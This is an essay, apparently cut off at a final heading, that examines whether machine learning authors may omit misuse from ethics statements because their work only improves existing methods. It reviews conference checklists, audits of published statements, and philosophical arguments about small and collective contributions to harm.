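# Does building on existing methods justify leaving out misuse? The "no new capability" argument in research ethics statements

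## What do ethics statements ask authors to say about misuse?

An ethics statement is the part of a research paper in which the authors discuss its effects on society. Some venues call it a broader impact statement or an impact statement. Large machine learning conferences have asked for some form of ethics statement since 2020. They want authors to consider misuse, among other things. Misuse is the deliberate use of a method or system to harm other people. Not all harm comes from misuse. For example, a diagnostic program that overlooks a tumour does harm even though nobody has misused it.

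Most methods that can be misused also have good uses, and these methods are usually called dual-use. For example, voice-cloning software can let a patient who is losing her speech keep sounding like herself, but it can also let a scammer call an old man in his granddaughter's voice.

Suppose a published program can copy a voice from five minutes of recorded speech, and a new paper gets the same result from ten seconds. The paper is incremental work, meaning research that makes an existing capability better, cheaper, faster or easier to use without creating a new kind. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to the baseline, which is the situation without the new work. Here the five-minute program is already on the internet, so the marginal risk comes from cases that program could not handle, such as people with at least ten seconds of speech online but less than five minutes.

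When asked about misuse, authors sometimes reply that their method only improves on existing ones and so adds no misuse risk worth discussing. This is the "no new capability" argument. Whether it is an adequate answer depends first on the question, which varies by venue.

### From a proposal to a checklist

Before 2020, few checks on computer science research addressed misuse. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reviews these earlier checks. Institutional review boards, which approve studies on people before they begin, look at direct effects on participants much more than at what others may later do with the findings. Funding bodies ask about wider effects, but mostly in wording that invites applicants to list benefits.

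In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed using peer review to have researchers consider the downstream consequences of their work before publication. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) summarises the proposal's aims, which included making impacts more visible to the research community and encouraging work on reducing the bad ones.

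In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every submission to include a statement of broader impact covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit. When the organisers announced the rule, they asked researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses" of their work as well as its benefits.

The organisers' template also let authors write that the section was not applicable. The accompanying guidance offered this option for work that was very theoretical, or so general that its authors foresaw no particular application. It did not list resemblance to earlier work as a reason for opting out. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found that about one accepted paper in ten opted out.

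The organisers were inconsistent about enforcement. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the guidance ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Reviewers could flag papers, and flagged papers that were also technically strong went to a group of ethics advisers. The conference received more than 9,400 submissions that year, and Prunkl and colleagues report that only 13 reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data. Timing also limited the exercise, because the research was finished by submission and authors could change only how they wrote about it or what they released.

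The stand-alone statement lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to put the discussion. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist on responsible research, which asked whether authors had discussed potential negative societal impacts. Disinformation and surveillance were among the examples of malicious use. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. The discussion now had to fit within the ordinary page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, so any space given to misuse left less for results. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, written for research on language processing, draws largely on the NeurIPS one, and authors are again expected to discuss any potential positive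 or negative effects on society.

### Machine learning conferences in 2026

The NeurIPS checklist now has sixteen questions, and NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without it, with no review. The tenth question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of a sentence or two. On this question, "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact at all, and authors who answer "N/A" or "no" should explain why.

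The guidelines under the question tell authors to *consider* harms from misuse, which is weaker than telling them to write about those harms. But if there is a direct path from the paper to a negative application, the guidelines say authors should point it out. NeurIPS gives the example of "an improvement in the quality of generative models", which somebody could use to make deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) for disinformation. Improving an image generator is typical incremental work, so the organisers clearly did not think that building on existing methods exempts a paper from the rule. They do excuse generic algorithms for training neural networks, but because such work is far removed from any particular harm, not because the harm is already possible.

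The separate Code of Ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers is more specific about some kinds of misuse. Researchers should say whether their approach could facilitate deception that leads to theft, fraud or harassment, and whether it could be used to impersonate public figures. This clearly covers the ten-second voice copier. For risks of death or physical injury, the Code again asks only that contributors consider foreseeable misuse. Under the eleventh checklist question, authors who release models or datasets with a high risk of misuse should also describe their safeguards, such as usage guidelines, restricted access or filters.

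These answers can be short. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) improve on earlier ways of finding the components a language model uses to retrieve information from a long text. They answered "yes" to the tenth question in one sentence that points to an appendix on benefits, fairness and a possible misuse. The appendix says an attacker could remove one of the model's abilities by suppressing those components. They answered "N/A" to the question on safeguards, explaining that they were releasing only diagnostic code and small test sets.

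ICML, another large general conference, still requires a stand-alone statement in every 2026 paper, outside the page limit. It also supplies text that authors may copy word for word. The text says that the goal of the work is to advance machine learning and that there are many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." The organisers intend this text for papers whose implications are the well-established ones of progress in the field. They encourage authors to consider whether anything deserves discussion, and remind them that ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper.

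ICML's *Research Ethics* policy sets a higher standard for some papers than the two ready-made sentences in the call for papers, though an author who reads only the call could think those are always enough. When risks are directly associated with a method or application, the conference expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify them and to discuss them thoughtfully, and it strongly encourages authors to propose mitigations. Authors don't need to cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods comprehensively. This standard, too, depends on how closely the work is connected to the harm. The voice copier is closely connected, and I see no reading of the policy under which the ready-made text would be enough for it.

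ICLR, the third of the large general conferences, makes the ethics statement optional. Its guidelines for the 2027 meeting recommend a statement of at most one page to authors who feel that their paper raises questions under the conference's Code of Ethics. The suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". All authors must read and acknowledge the Code, in which ICLR asks contributors to discuss the wider impacts of their work "whenever necessary". The Code does not mention misuse by name, and authors decide for themselves when a discussion is necessary.

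Journals also have to decide which papers should discuss misuse. TMLR, a machine learning journal, expects papers to include defences or other mitigations when a method, such as a new technique for attacking models, might give malicious people unbalanced power. The journal also acknowledges in its guidelines that real-world impact often comes from the accumulated progress of many papers, which makes it hard to attribute to any one of them. That difficulty accounts for much of the appeal of the "no new capability" argument.

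### Security conferences

Computer security researchers routinely publish attacks, so their venues have had more reason to worry about readers with bad intentions. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) says that research may "enable malicious actors by disclosing tools, methods, or vulnerabilities".

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, introduced new ethics guidelines for its 2025 edition and gave authors an extra page to discuss ethics, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024). For 2026, it required every submission to include a stakeholder-based analysis, in which authors identify the people the research may affect and weigh the benefits and harms to them.

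USENIX's 2026 rules also require authors to attest that they considered the ethics of the research, that they believe they did it ethically, and that their plans for afterwards, including after publication, are ethical. Authors explain their reasoning in an appendix of up to one page. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which compares the mandates of six security venues, reports that USENIX authors must list their mitigations or, if they offer none, the risks they have left unmitigated. That leaves authors little room to say they have nothing to add. For the 2027 conference, USENIX says that papers within its scope "frequently, if not always" raise ethical issues, and that authors should address these before doing the research.

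Happe and Cito's comparison shows that the other five venues ask for less. In the table, "conditional" means that a rule applies only to some papers or that the venue encourages the item but doesn't require it.

| Conference | Titled ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Dual use or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | required | required | required | conditional |
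| IEEE S&P | required | conditional | conditional | no rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | no rule | required | no rule | no rule |
| ACM CCS | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| NDSS | conditional | required | conditional | no rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | no rule | no rule | no rule | no rule |

None of these venues requires every paper to discuss misuse by name. The duty to discuss it comes mostly from the requirement to weigh harms. NDSS, for instance, asks authors to anticipate the negative consequences of both conducting and publishing their research, and it is hard to see how a paper that describes an attack could do this without mentioning attackers. ACM CCS, which follows the USENIX policy, adds that approval from an institutional board is not always sufficient, so authors must reason about the ethics themselves.

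### What happens to authors who leave misuse out

All six security venues may reject a paper that deals inadequately with ethics, and the chairs of USENIX Security may do so without sending it to reviewers. The machine learning conferences mainly penalize missing paperwork and serious breaches. NeurIPS rejects papers that have no checklist, but generally does not reject them for answering "no" or "N/A". Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML can flag a paper for ethics review. The ethics reviewers then comment on the paper but cannot reject it, though the program chairs may do so in extreme cases. ICLR may also reject work that violates its Code. For violations of its own Code, NeurIPS can go as far as revoking a paper's publication status and informing the authors' home institutions.

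Unless a reviewer objects, an incremental paper that doesn't mention misuse is unlikely to face any of these sanctions at a machine learning conference. NeurIPS instructs its reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts, so discussing misuse should not count against a paper either, at least in principle.

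## What does the "no new capability" argument say, and how often is it made?

*3D Multi-bodies* (Biggs, Graham and colleagues, 2020) offers a clear example of the argument, from the year in which NeurIPS required a stand-alone statement. The paper describes a program that reconstructs a person's body in three dimensions from one photograph, even when furniture or other people hide part of it. When the legs are hidden, many poses fit the photograph, so the program produces several plausible bodies instead of one.

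The improvement over earlier methods was modest. On 3DPW, a test set of real scenes, the program with one guess placed the body's joints an average of 93.8 millimetres from their true positions, compared with 96.9 for SPIN, the best earlier one-guess method. On a second measure, which lines up the reconstructed body with the real one before comparing them, the program did slightly worse than SPIN (59.9 millimetres against 59.3). The authors cared more about results with several guesses. With 25, the closest was off by 75.8 millimetres on average, although somebody using the program on a new photograph would not know which guess was closest.

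In a broader impact statement of about 150 words, Biggs and colleagues concede that bad actors might misuse software that analyzes people automatically. They argue that their method is not a form of biometrics because it recovers only overall shape and pose, not the face, and they consider shape and pose insufficient to identify anyone. Later research on surveillance can check this factual claim.

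They then make the "no new capability" argument, writing that the method improves on existing capabilities but "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning". They conclude that it is "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone".

Finally, they say that any negative use should be weighed against positive uses, and they list eight areas of legitimate application, from virtual reality to assistance for elderly people. The only negative use they name is identification, which they have already ruled out.

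This balancing is hard to reconcile with the argument just before it. Earlier methods could already help to some extent with virtual reality and elderly care, just as they could already help a misuser. If harms that were already possible don't count, then benefits that were already possible shouldn't either, and only the benefit and harm that the new program adds should be compared. Biggs and colleagues instead count all the benefits of understanding body poses, but only the harm that their own paper adds.

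### The argument in five steps

Biggs and colleagues leave some of their premises unstated. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The work improves an existing capability and does not create a new kind.
2. People who want to misuse that capability already have it.
3. So the work adds no real misuse risk.
4. An ethics statement needs to discuss only the risk that the work adds.
5. So the authors may leave misuse out.

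Biggs and colleagues are more cautious than this list, since they write "unlikely" and do mention misuse. But they use the argument to settle the matter in two sentences, without saying how someone might misuse three-dimensional reconstructions of strangers' bodies. Other authors write nothing about misuse. The same premises are used to conclude that authors may say nothing about it or that they may say very little.

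The argument is weakest where it moves from "not radical" to "unlikely to facilitate misuse". An improvement can make misuse easier without being radical. The ten-second voice copier is not radical, yet it lets a scammer imitate people whom the older program could not copy. Researchers who know their field thoroughly can judge whether a method is radical by comparing it with other work, but they may not know what was stopping misusers, and whether the method facilitates misuse depends on that.

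The conclusion does follow if we add the premise that the improvement makes no difference to anyone who would misuse the capability. This premise is sometimes true. The older tool may already do everything a misuser wants, or the main obstacle may be something else, such as getting the photographs. A three-millimetre improvement in joint position, averaged over a test set, probably matters to very few people.

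But Biggs and colleagues were aiming for more than three millimetres. In their introduction, they call heavily hidden bodies the main weakness of existing methods and say such failures are common in applications because of clutter and crowds. Anyone who wanted to analyse strangers in a crowd would have run into the same weakness. I don't know whether the program helped anybody do this. Still, the authors knew where earlier methods failed and could have asked who would benefit from fixing them.

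The phrase "already available to anyone" is also a problem. SPIN and other earlier methods were already available, but the new method became available only with the paper. Read literally, the sentence is a reassurance about misuse of the earlier methods, although the conference had asked about the new one.

By contrast, the claim that authors need to discuss only added risk is a moral one, so no measurement can settle it. Someone could accept that a paper adds no risk and still think its authors should describe the danger, because they understand it better than most readers.

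### Four variants

Authors also use related arguments to play down misuse. It helps to distinguish them, because a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

Biggs and colleagues appeal to availability when they argue that misusers could use the older tool anyway. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) make a narrower appeal of this kind in the NeurIPS checklist for *Majority of the Bests*. They answer "yes" to the question of whether they describe safeguards for any risky models or datasets they release, and explain that they are releasing no new dataset and that everything they used is "already open-source and public". This describes no safeguard, so "N/A" would have been a more natural answer. Their reasoning is sound for that question, though, since they cannot restrict access to models that other people have already released. It would not work for their method, which is new.

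Other authors say the risks come from the underlying model. Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, study language models that start from a row of blanks and fill in several at a time. Filling in more blanks per step is faster but causes mistakes, because words chosen at the same time may not fit together. Their method, ADAS, holds back a word that depends heavily on another word that is still uncertain. It requires no further training. They tested it on two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. When the models filled in at least four blanks per step, ADAS raised scores on mathematics and coding tests by about nine percentage points for one model and ten for the other. It used the same number of steps, but each took about 3% longer.

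Sahin and colleagues admit in their discussion of broader impacts that "faster or higher-quality generation could indirectly increase misuse risks", giving automated spam as an example. They then point out that ADAS is not a new model, dataset or deployed system, and conclude that the risks are "inherited from the underlying models".

Knowing that a risk comes from an existing model doesn't tell us how large the risk is now. A better sampler can make spam cheaper to produce even though the spam still depends on the underlying language model, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge one sentence earlier. They released no new model, but they did release the code for ADAS, which anyone with one of the underlying models can add. It is unclear how much this would help a spammer, because they tested ADAS only on mathematics and code and list open-ended writing among the things they didn't test.

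A paper may also share a risk with its whole field. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a 2020 statement by Zhou and colleagues, who describe the benefits of their method, then add that any reinforcement learning method (one that trains a program through rewards) could be applied to military activities. "Our work is no exception," they write. Zhou and colleagues at least name the risk. That a risk is shared would be a much weaker reason for leaving it out, since every author in the field could give the same reason and then no paper would mention it. A shared risk can also be large, and each paper may still add to it.

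The last variant is that a method is too general to have consequences worth discussing. This argument doesn't depend on whether the method builds on earlier work, so researchers could also make it about an entirely new algorithm. Rakhsha and colleagues provide an example. Their method applies when a language model can attempt a question many times. A common approach is to generate, say, 128 answers, have a second model score them, and keep the one with the highest score. Because the scoring is imperfect, Rakhsha and colleagues repeatedly draw small random samples from the 128, pick the top scorer in each, and choose the answer that wins most often. This beat the common approach in 25 of 30 test set-ups.

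Rakhsha and colleagues answered "N/A" to the checklist question about societal impacts. They explained that their technique was general and its impacts depend heavily on how people use the models, so a detailed discussion "falls outside the scope of this work". Strictly speaking, this reason doesn't support "N/A", because impacts that depend on use are still impacts.

Even so, I find this variant the most defensible in this case. The method works only on tasks with a definite final answer, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, and it is hard to see how that would lead directly to any particular misuse. The NeurIPS guidelines exempt generic training algorithms for much the same reason.

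Sometimes a paper really does add no capability. Happe and Cito audited other researchers' papers about programs that attack computer systems, and they write in their ethics statement that the study involves "no new offensive capability". They neither built nor improved an attack program, so they have a stronger case than Biggs and colleagues or Sahin and colleagues, who improved an existing capability and then said that it was not new.

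### What authors claim elsewhere in their papers

Reviewers want a method to be new and to work better than its predecessors, so the rest of a paper tends to weaken any claim that the work changes little. Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied the values expressed in influential machine learning papers. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, Birhane's team found that accuracy, efficiency and generalisation were common, while open consideration of benefits or harms to society was extremely rare.

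The same values appear in ethics statements. Of the 300 that Nanayakkara and colleagues coded, 30% discussed efficiency, 15% discussed how widely a method applies and 13% discussed accuracy. Authors mostly presented these as good things, often without saying who would benefit.

Biggs and colleagues also claim novelty, writing that, as far as they know, theirs is the first paper to look specifically at deep learning for reconstructing the full surface of the body from ambiguous images. A few pages later, they describe the same work as an improvement that introduces no radical new capability.

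A technique can be the first of its kind even though its purpose, recovering a body from a picture, is old. An author's claim of technical novelty therefore does not prove that the "no new capability" argument fails. The argument does conflict with a claim that people can now do something more cheaply, more reliably or with less skill. Those people include misusers, and authors who expect them to gain nothing from the improvement should be able to say why.

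Sahin and colleagues credit ADAS with potentially reducing costs and making existing models more practical to use. In the same paragraph, however, they attribute any misuse that might result from the lower costs to the underlying models. Rakhsha and colleagues are more consistent, because their checklist answer leaves out both benefits and harms.

Claims about wider access raise the problem most clearly. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 17 of the 300 statements, or 5.7%, presented the work as making technology available to more people or organisations. One group hoped to "help all the amateurs to use machine learning without any hassle". Of the 54 papers on attack programs that Happe and Cito audited, 39 justified the work by citing the shortage of professional security testers or the wish to democratise security. A program that does part of an expert's job is useful to people who cannot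 hire the expert, including some criminals.

Some authors who make existing technology cheaper or easier to use do consider the harm this could enable. Nanayakkara and colleagues single out Hong and colleagues, who developed a technique that makes it easier to create content with generative models. Hong and colleagues welcomed the wider access but warned that it "can lower the technical entry barrier to misusers of this technology", giving harmful deepfakes as an example. In another statement from the same year, the authors say that their techniques could make neural-network devices more affordable and so worsen heavy surveillance. Both groups reached the opposite conclusion from Biggs and colleagues in only a few sentences.

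### What the audits counted

Several research groups have audited what authors write about ethics. Nanayakkara and colleagues and Ashurst and colleagues studied NeurIPS 2020 papers. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, studied research on generating and analysing music, and Happe and Cito studied computer security research. None of these audits counted the "no new capability" argument, so the table gives the closest figure from each.

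| Audit | What it covered | Closest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | 300 statements from NeurIPS 2020 | 9% said that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences |
| Ashurst and colleagues | all 1,898 statements from NeurIPS 2020 | 10% opted out of discussing impact |
| Barnett and colleagues | papers from two music conferences, plus 25 prominent papers | 72% of papers at one conference had no ethics statement |
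| Happe and Cito | 54 papers on attack programs, 2023–2026 | 43% did not mention dual use |

Nanayakkara and colleagues came closest to counting how often the argument is made. They read the statements from NeurIPS papers in random order, sorting passages into themes, until further statements added little. They report that some authors see limited consequences in their work because it builds on existing work and does not significantly change what is technologically possible, and they quote Biggs and colleagues as the example. But they gave numbers only for certain themes, such as the kinds of impact that authors discussed. They gave none for how authors expressed impacts, which is where they placed the "no new capability" argument, so we learn only that more than one author in the sample made it.

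They did count authors who appealed to theory, which is close to saying that a method is too general. In 27 statements, authors said that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 30, authors acknowledged that the work was theoretical but still discussed possible or indirect consequences.

To calculate their opt-out rate, Ashurst and colleagues treated every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which were opt-outs. The rate therefore excludes Biggs and colleagues, and anyone else who took more than 60 words to explain that their work added nothing new, so it doesn't measure how often researchers make the argument. The rate was 25% for papers in the theory category and 2% for those in applications, where misuse is usually easier to imagine.

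A few of the shorter statements resemble the argument. Ashurst and colleagues had trouble classifying 74 of them, including one whose authors expected no impacts beyond those "well understood by now". They also noted, without giving a number, that some authors considered only whether their work introduced *new* societal impacts.

Their word counts give a rough idea of how little authors wrote about deliberate harm in general. The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the 1,898 statements, so at most 6% of the statements contain it. This count misses other terms for the same thing, such as "bad actors", which Biggs and colleagues used.

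Researchers may make this argument partly because they are in a hurry and it lets them dismiss misuse in two sentences. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS 2020, and found that the majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. Ashurst and colleagues add that just under half had spent less than one hour.

Barnett and colleagues examined ethics statements at the 2024 meeting of ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, where the statements were optional. Authors could use an extra page for ethics without losing space for the rest of the paper. Only 37 of 133 papers included a statement, and 29 of these discussed ethical implications. Most of the other eight just reported that a review board had approved the study. Five of the 29 mentioned that somebody could misuse the work to copy or impersonate a voice.

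The same audit covers 25 prominent papers on music generation, 13 of which had some form of ethics statement. Barnett and colleagues observe that many of these authors seemed to be defending their work against criticism in advance instead of facing its possible harms. Moûsai, for example, collected roughly 50,000 songs from Spotify and used its statement to argue that copyright law allowed this. Barnett and colleagues did not look for the "no new capability" argument, which would serve the same defensive purpose.

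Even security papers often leave out misuse, although nobody who builds an attack program can overlook the possibility of attacks. Happe and Cito examined papers in which language models choose and carry out the steps of breaking into a computer system, as professional testers do with the owner's permission. Of these papers, 57% recognised dual use, including those that only mentioned it in passing, and 35% gave a concrete example or impact.

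Only 15% of the papers reported a concrete mitigation, such as restricting access to the code for security reasons or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. The share rises to about a third if general security advice counts too. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 24 reported no concrete mitigation. But 91% of all the papers described precautions to protect the experiment itself, such as running the program in an isolated environment.

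The "no new capability" argument would be somewhat plausible in this field. Happe and Cito note that most of the programs automate well-known attacks, and only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability. Some of the 23 papers that never mentioned dual use may have left it out for this reason. Other authors may have run out of space or not thought about it.

Even a careful count of published statements would miss some authors who rely on the argument, because those who are fully convinced by it have no reason to write it down. The NeurIPS checklist is probably the best place to start, because authors who answer "no" or "N/A" are supposed to explain why. Sorting those explanations by variant would at least show how often authors give this reason when asked.

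## If a paper adds only a little risk, may its authors say nothing?

Suppose the ten-second voice copier adds very little misuse risk beyond that of the five-minute program. Its authors still have to show that this justifies leaving misuse out of their ethics statement. Moral philosophers have debated similar reasoning for decades, using examples such as voting, pollution and weapons research. In these cases many people together bring about something important, yet each can say that their own act makes little or no difference.

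In "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", first published in 1975 and translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover (2003) describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that a hired killer could truthfully say the same.

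Glover separates the claim that an act makes too little difference to matter from the claim that it makes no difference at all. People who say their act makes no difference may mean that somebody else would step in, or that one person cannot change the result. Authors who play down misuse could likewise mean that their contribution is too small to matter, that someone else would have published it anyway, or that the harm would happen regardless, and each of these claims depends on different facts.

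### Too small to matter

Nobody can attend to every tiny risk. A program that opens image files slightly faster saves a forger a few seconds, and a paper that warned about this would waste its readers' time. Glover accepts the excuse that an effect is too small to matter when such effects never add up to a harm that anyone could notice. For example, if only one person in the country runs a heater during an electricity shortage, Glover is inclined to count the harm as zero.

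When the effects do add up, Glover rejects the excuse. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers lose as much food as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, an act still counts even if its effect is too small to notice. If it takes a hundred such acts to do noticeable harm, each has done a hundredth of it.

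In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim. Now each of them presses a button that increases the current to all thousand victims by an amount too small for anyone to feel. The victims end up in the same severe pain. Parfit argues that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before, even though none of them makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

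The stories of the bandits and torturers show that a small harm still counts when many people contribute to it, as many do in machine learning. They don't show that publishing a slightly risky paper is wrong, because bandits and torturers do nothing but harm, whereas most papers do some good. Suppose that each of 10,000 papers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a serious fraud scheme, independently of the others. Every author could call that chance negligible, but on average the papers would enable one scheme, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

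Parfit argues that we can usually ignore very small chances, but not when they could affect a great many people or when people take them a great many times. He grants that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But if there were many nuclear reactors, each with many components, and every component had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, there would soon be a catastrophe if engineers ignored such chances.

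Authors may also call a contribution small because its effect on each use is small. Suppose a slightly more natural voice raises the share of scam calls that succeed from 2.00% to 2.01%. No scammer would notice the change, but over a million calls it would mean a hundred more victims.

### When one paper in twenty does the damage

Some small contributions have no effect until enough of them add up. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that an act can be wrong even if it will almost certainly change nothing, because of what it might trigger. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their chances, is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird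 after every sale.

The same calculation works for research. Suppose that every twentieth paper on a method lowers a barrier, meaning something that had kept would-be misusers from succeeding, and causes 20 units of harm. A unit might be one successful fraud. The other nineteen papers do no harm by themselves. If the authors of a new paper don't know its place in the sequence, then:

expected harm = (1/20 × 20) + (19/20 × 0) = 1 unit

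These authors can truthfully say that their paper has a 95% chance of doing no harm, but not that its expected harm is zero. The expected harm stays the same if barriers fall less often but the resulting harm grows in proportion. If one paper in a hundred caused 100 units of harm, the expected harm would still be one unit per paper.

Kagan then corrects the first version of his calculation. Applied to research, the correction is that a paper's effect depends on how many papers the field eventually produces. Suppose the field produces exactly 60 papers before it moves on. Without any one of them there would have been 59, and the third barrier would have stayed up. So each of the 60 papers made a difference of 20 units, whichever came last. If the field produces 67 papers, removing any one leaves 66 and the same three barriers fall, so no single paper made a difference, not even the sixtieth.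 Authors who don't know the total should assume a 1 in 20 chance that it is a multiple of 20, which again gives an expected difference of one unit.

The calculation fails when authors know more than this. Kagan describes a shopper who has reliable information that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A 67th purchase triggers nothing, so its expected harm is zero.

Kagan treats such knowledge as rare. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that we often have it, at least roughly. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts. The chance of this would have to be about 1 in 5,000 for the expected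 effect to be one shirt, but given Richard's usual sales, it is far lower. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, and that even a small buffer, if reliable, makes a single purchase very unlikely to matter.

In the research example, then, the 1 in 20 only reflects the authors' ignorance, and they should replace it if they have evidence. If something other than the quality of the method is stopping misusers, such as a lack of photographs, the authors might put the chance that their paper lowers a barrier at 1 in 2,000, which reduces the expected harm to 0.01 units. Evidence can also raise the estimate. If their paper fixes the best-known weakness of earlier methods, they might put the chance at 1 in 4, which gives 5 units.

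Alastair Norcross, who had defended a calculation like Kagan's, replies that the attacks on it fail. Budolfson's example also has an important limitation when applied to research, because Richard counts his sales afresh each month, whereas papers stay in the literature and later authors build on them. Suppose two papers have appeared since the last barrier fell. Researchers writing the third can be confident that their paper won't bring down the next barrier, but the twentieth paper may depend on theirs to do so. To treat their contribution as harmless, they would also have to expect the line of work to stop, or to switch to another approach, before that barrier falls.

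Kagan also makes the bolder claim that every harm of this kind has tipping points, even in a case like the torturers'. If a victim feels nothing at the first setting and agony at the last, at least one step in between must have felt different from the one before. Julia Nefsky disputed this argument in 2011. Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in the argument but did not show that its conclusion was false, and that the best theories of vagueness imply there is always a threshold. Fraud is simpler than pain, because a particular victim either sends the money or doesn't.

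### Someone else would have published it

Parfit gives what may be the best argument for ignoring a harm that somebody else would have caused. In his example, you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and if you save the arm, somebody else is certain to save the life. Parfit says you should save the arm, because the first person will live whatever you do. By the same reasoning, authors can disregard a harm that a rival would certainly have caused. If three other groups are about to publish the same method, holding the paper back may achieve very little.

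Glover, too, concedes that this excuse sometimes works. The weapons scientist in his example might have no influence on his colleagues, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. Taking the job could then have better consequences than refusing it.

People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned like this, but Glover doubts that the question helps. He draws on David Lyons, who argued that the question, properly asked, must describe the whole situation, including the fact that someone else is ready to do the same thing. Its answer then tends to be the same as when we ask about the single act.

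A better response is to ask when the replacement would have appeared. Suppose a technique enables 12 units of harm a year once it is public, and a rival would have published it three months later. The first paper then adds three units, which is far less than the technique's total harm but more than zero. Even if someone would have got there eventually, it could have taken them several years.

The rival might also have done things differently, such as keeping the code private. Glover makes a similar point about the scientist. If he refused the job, he could look for more useful research, while his replacement may not have been looking for useful work at all. A refusal on principle might also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues.

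Glover thinks people underestimate side effects that feed on themselves, which he calls spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. Omissions from ethics statements could spread in the same way if authors learn what to write from accepted papers, since each omission would make the next seem more normal. Glover warns that it is hard to tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow, so nobody could say how much one paper's omission contributes.

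But even if a rival would have published the same method, that excuses only the decision to publish. If the rival would not have mentioned misuse, a warning is the one thing the authors could add that the rival would not have. If the rival would have included a warning, then by publishing first without one, the authors leave readers unwarned at least until the rival's paper appears.

### The harm would happen regardless

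Authors might instead argue that misusers already have everything they need, so publishing another paper makes no difference. Parfit has an example that supports them. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that holds exactly a thousand pints and will carry the water to wounded men in the desert. If you arrive late and add another pint, a pint runs down the drain, so you have no moral reason to add yours. A paper that gives misusers nothing they can use is like that extra pint.

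In another of Parfit's cases, someone has tricked a man into drinking poison, and the man is about to die in pain. A third person can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit says the third person should do it, because the poisoned man loses nothing that matters and another person lives. Similarly, if the harm really is unavoidable and the paper does some good, its authors seem right to publish.

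However, Parfit also describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit finds it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, and argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

This reply is hard to use against authors whose work is incremental. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that changes nothing should belong to the harmful set. She notes that Parfit tried to say what belongs to the set, but later admitted that his principles left out the acts he was trying to capture. If a paper gives misusers nothing, I don't think sharing a topic with harmful papers makes it wrong to publish.

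A more useful question is whether the amount of harm is fixed. Glover contrasts an election, where a candidate either wins or loses and spare votes change nothing, with an electricity shortage, where each extra heater makes the power cut slightly longer. Misuse is usually more like the shortage. Voice fraud will happen without the ten-second copier, but its victims may not include people who have only ten seconds of speech online. So the fact that fraud will happen anyway doesn't show that there will be just as much of it without the copier.

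### Causing harm and disclosing it

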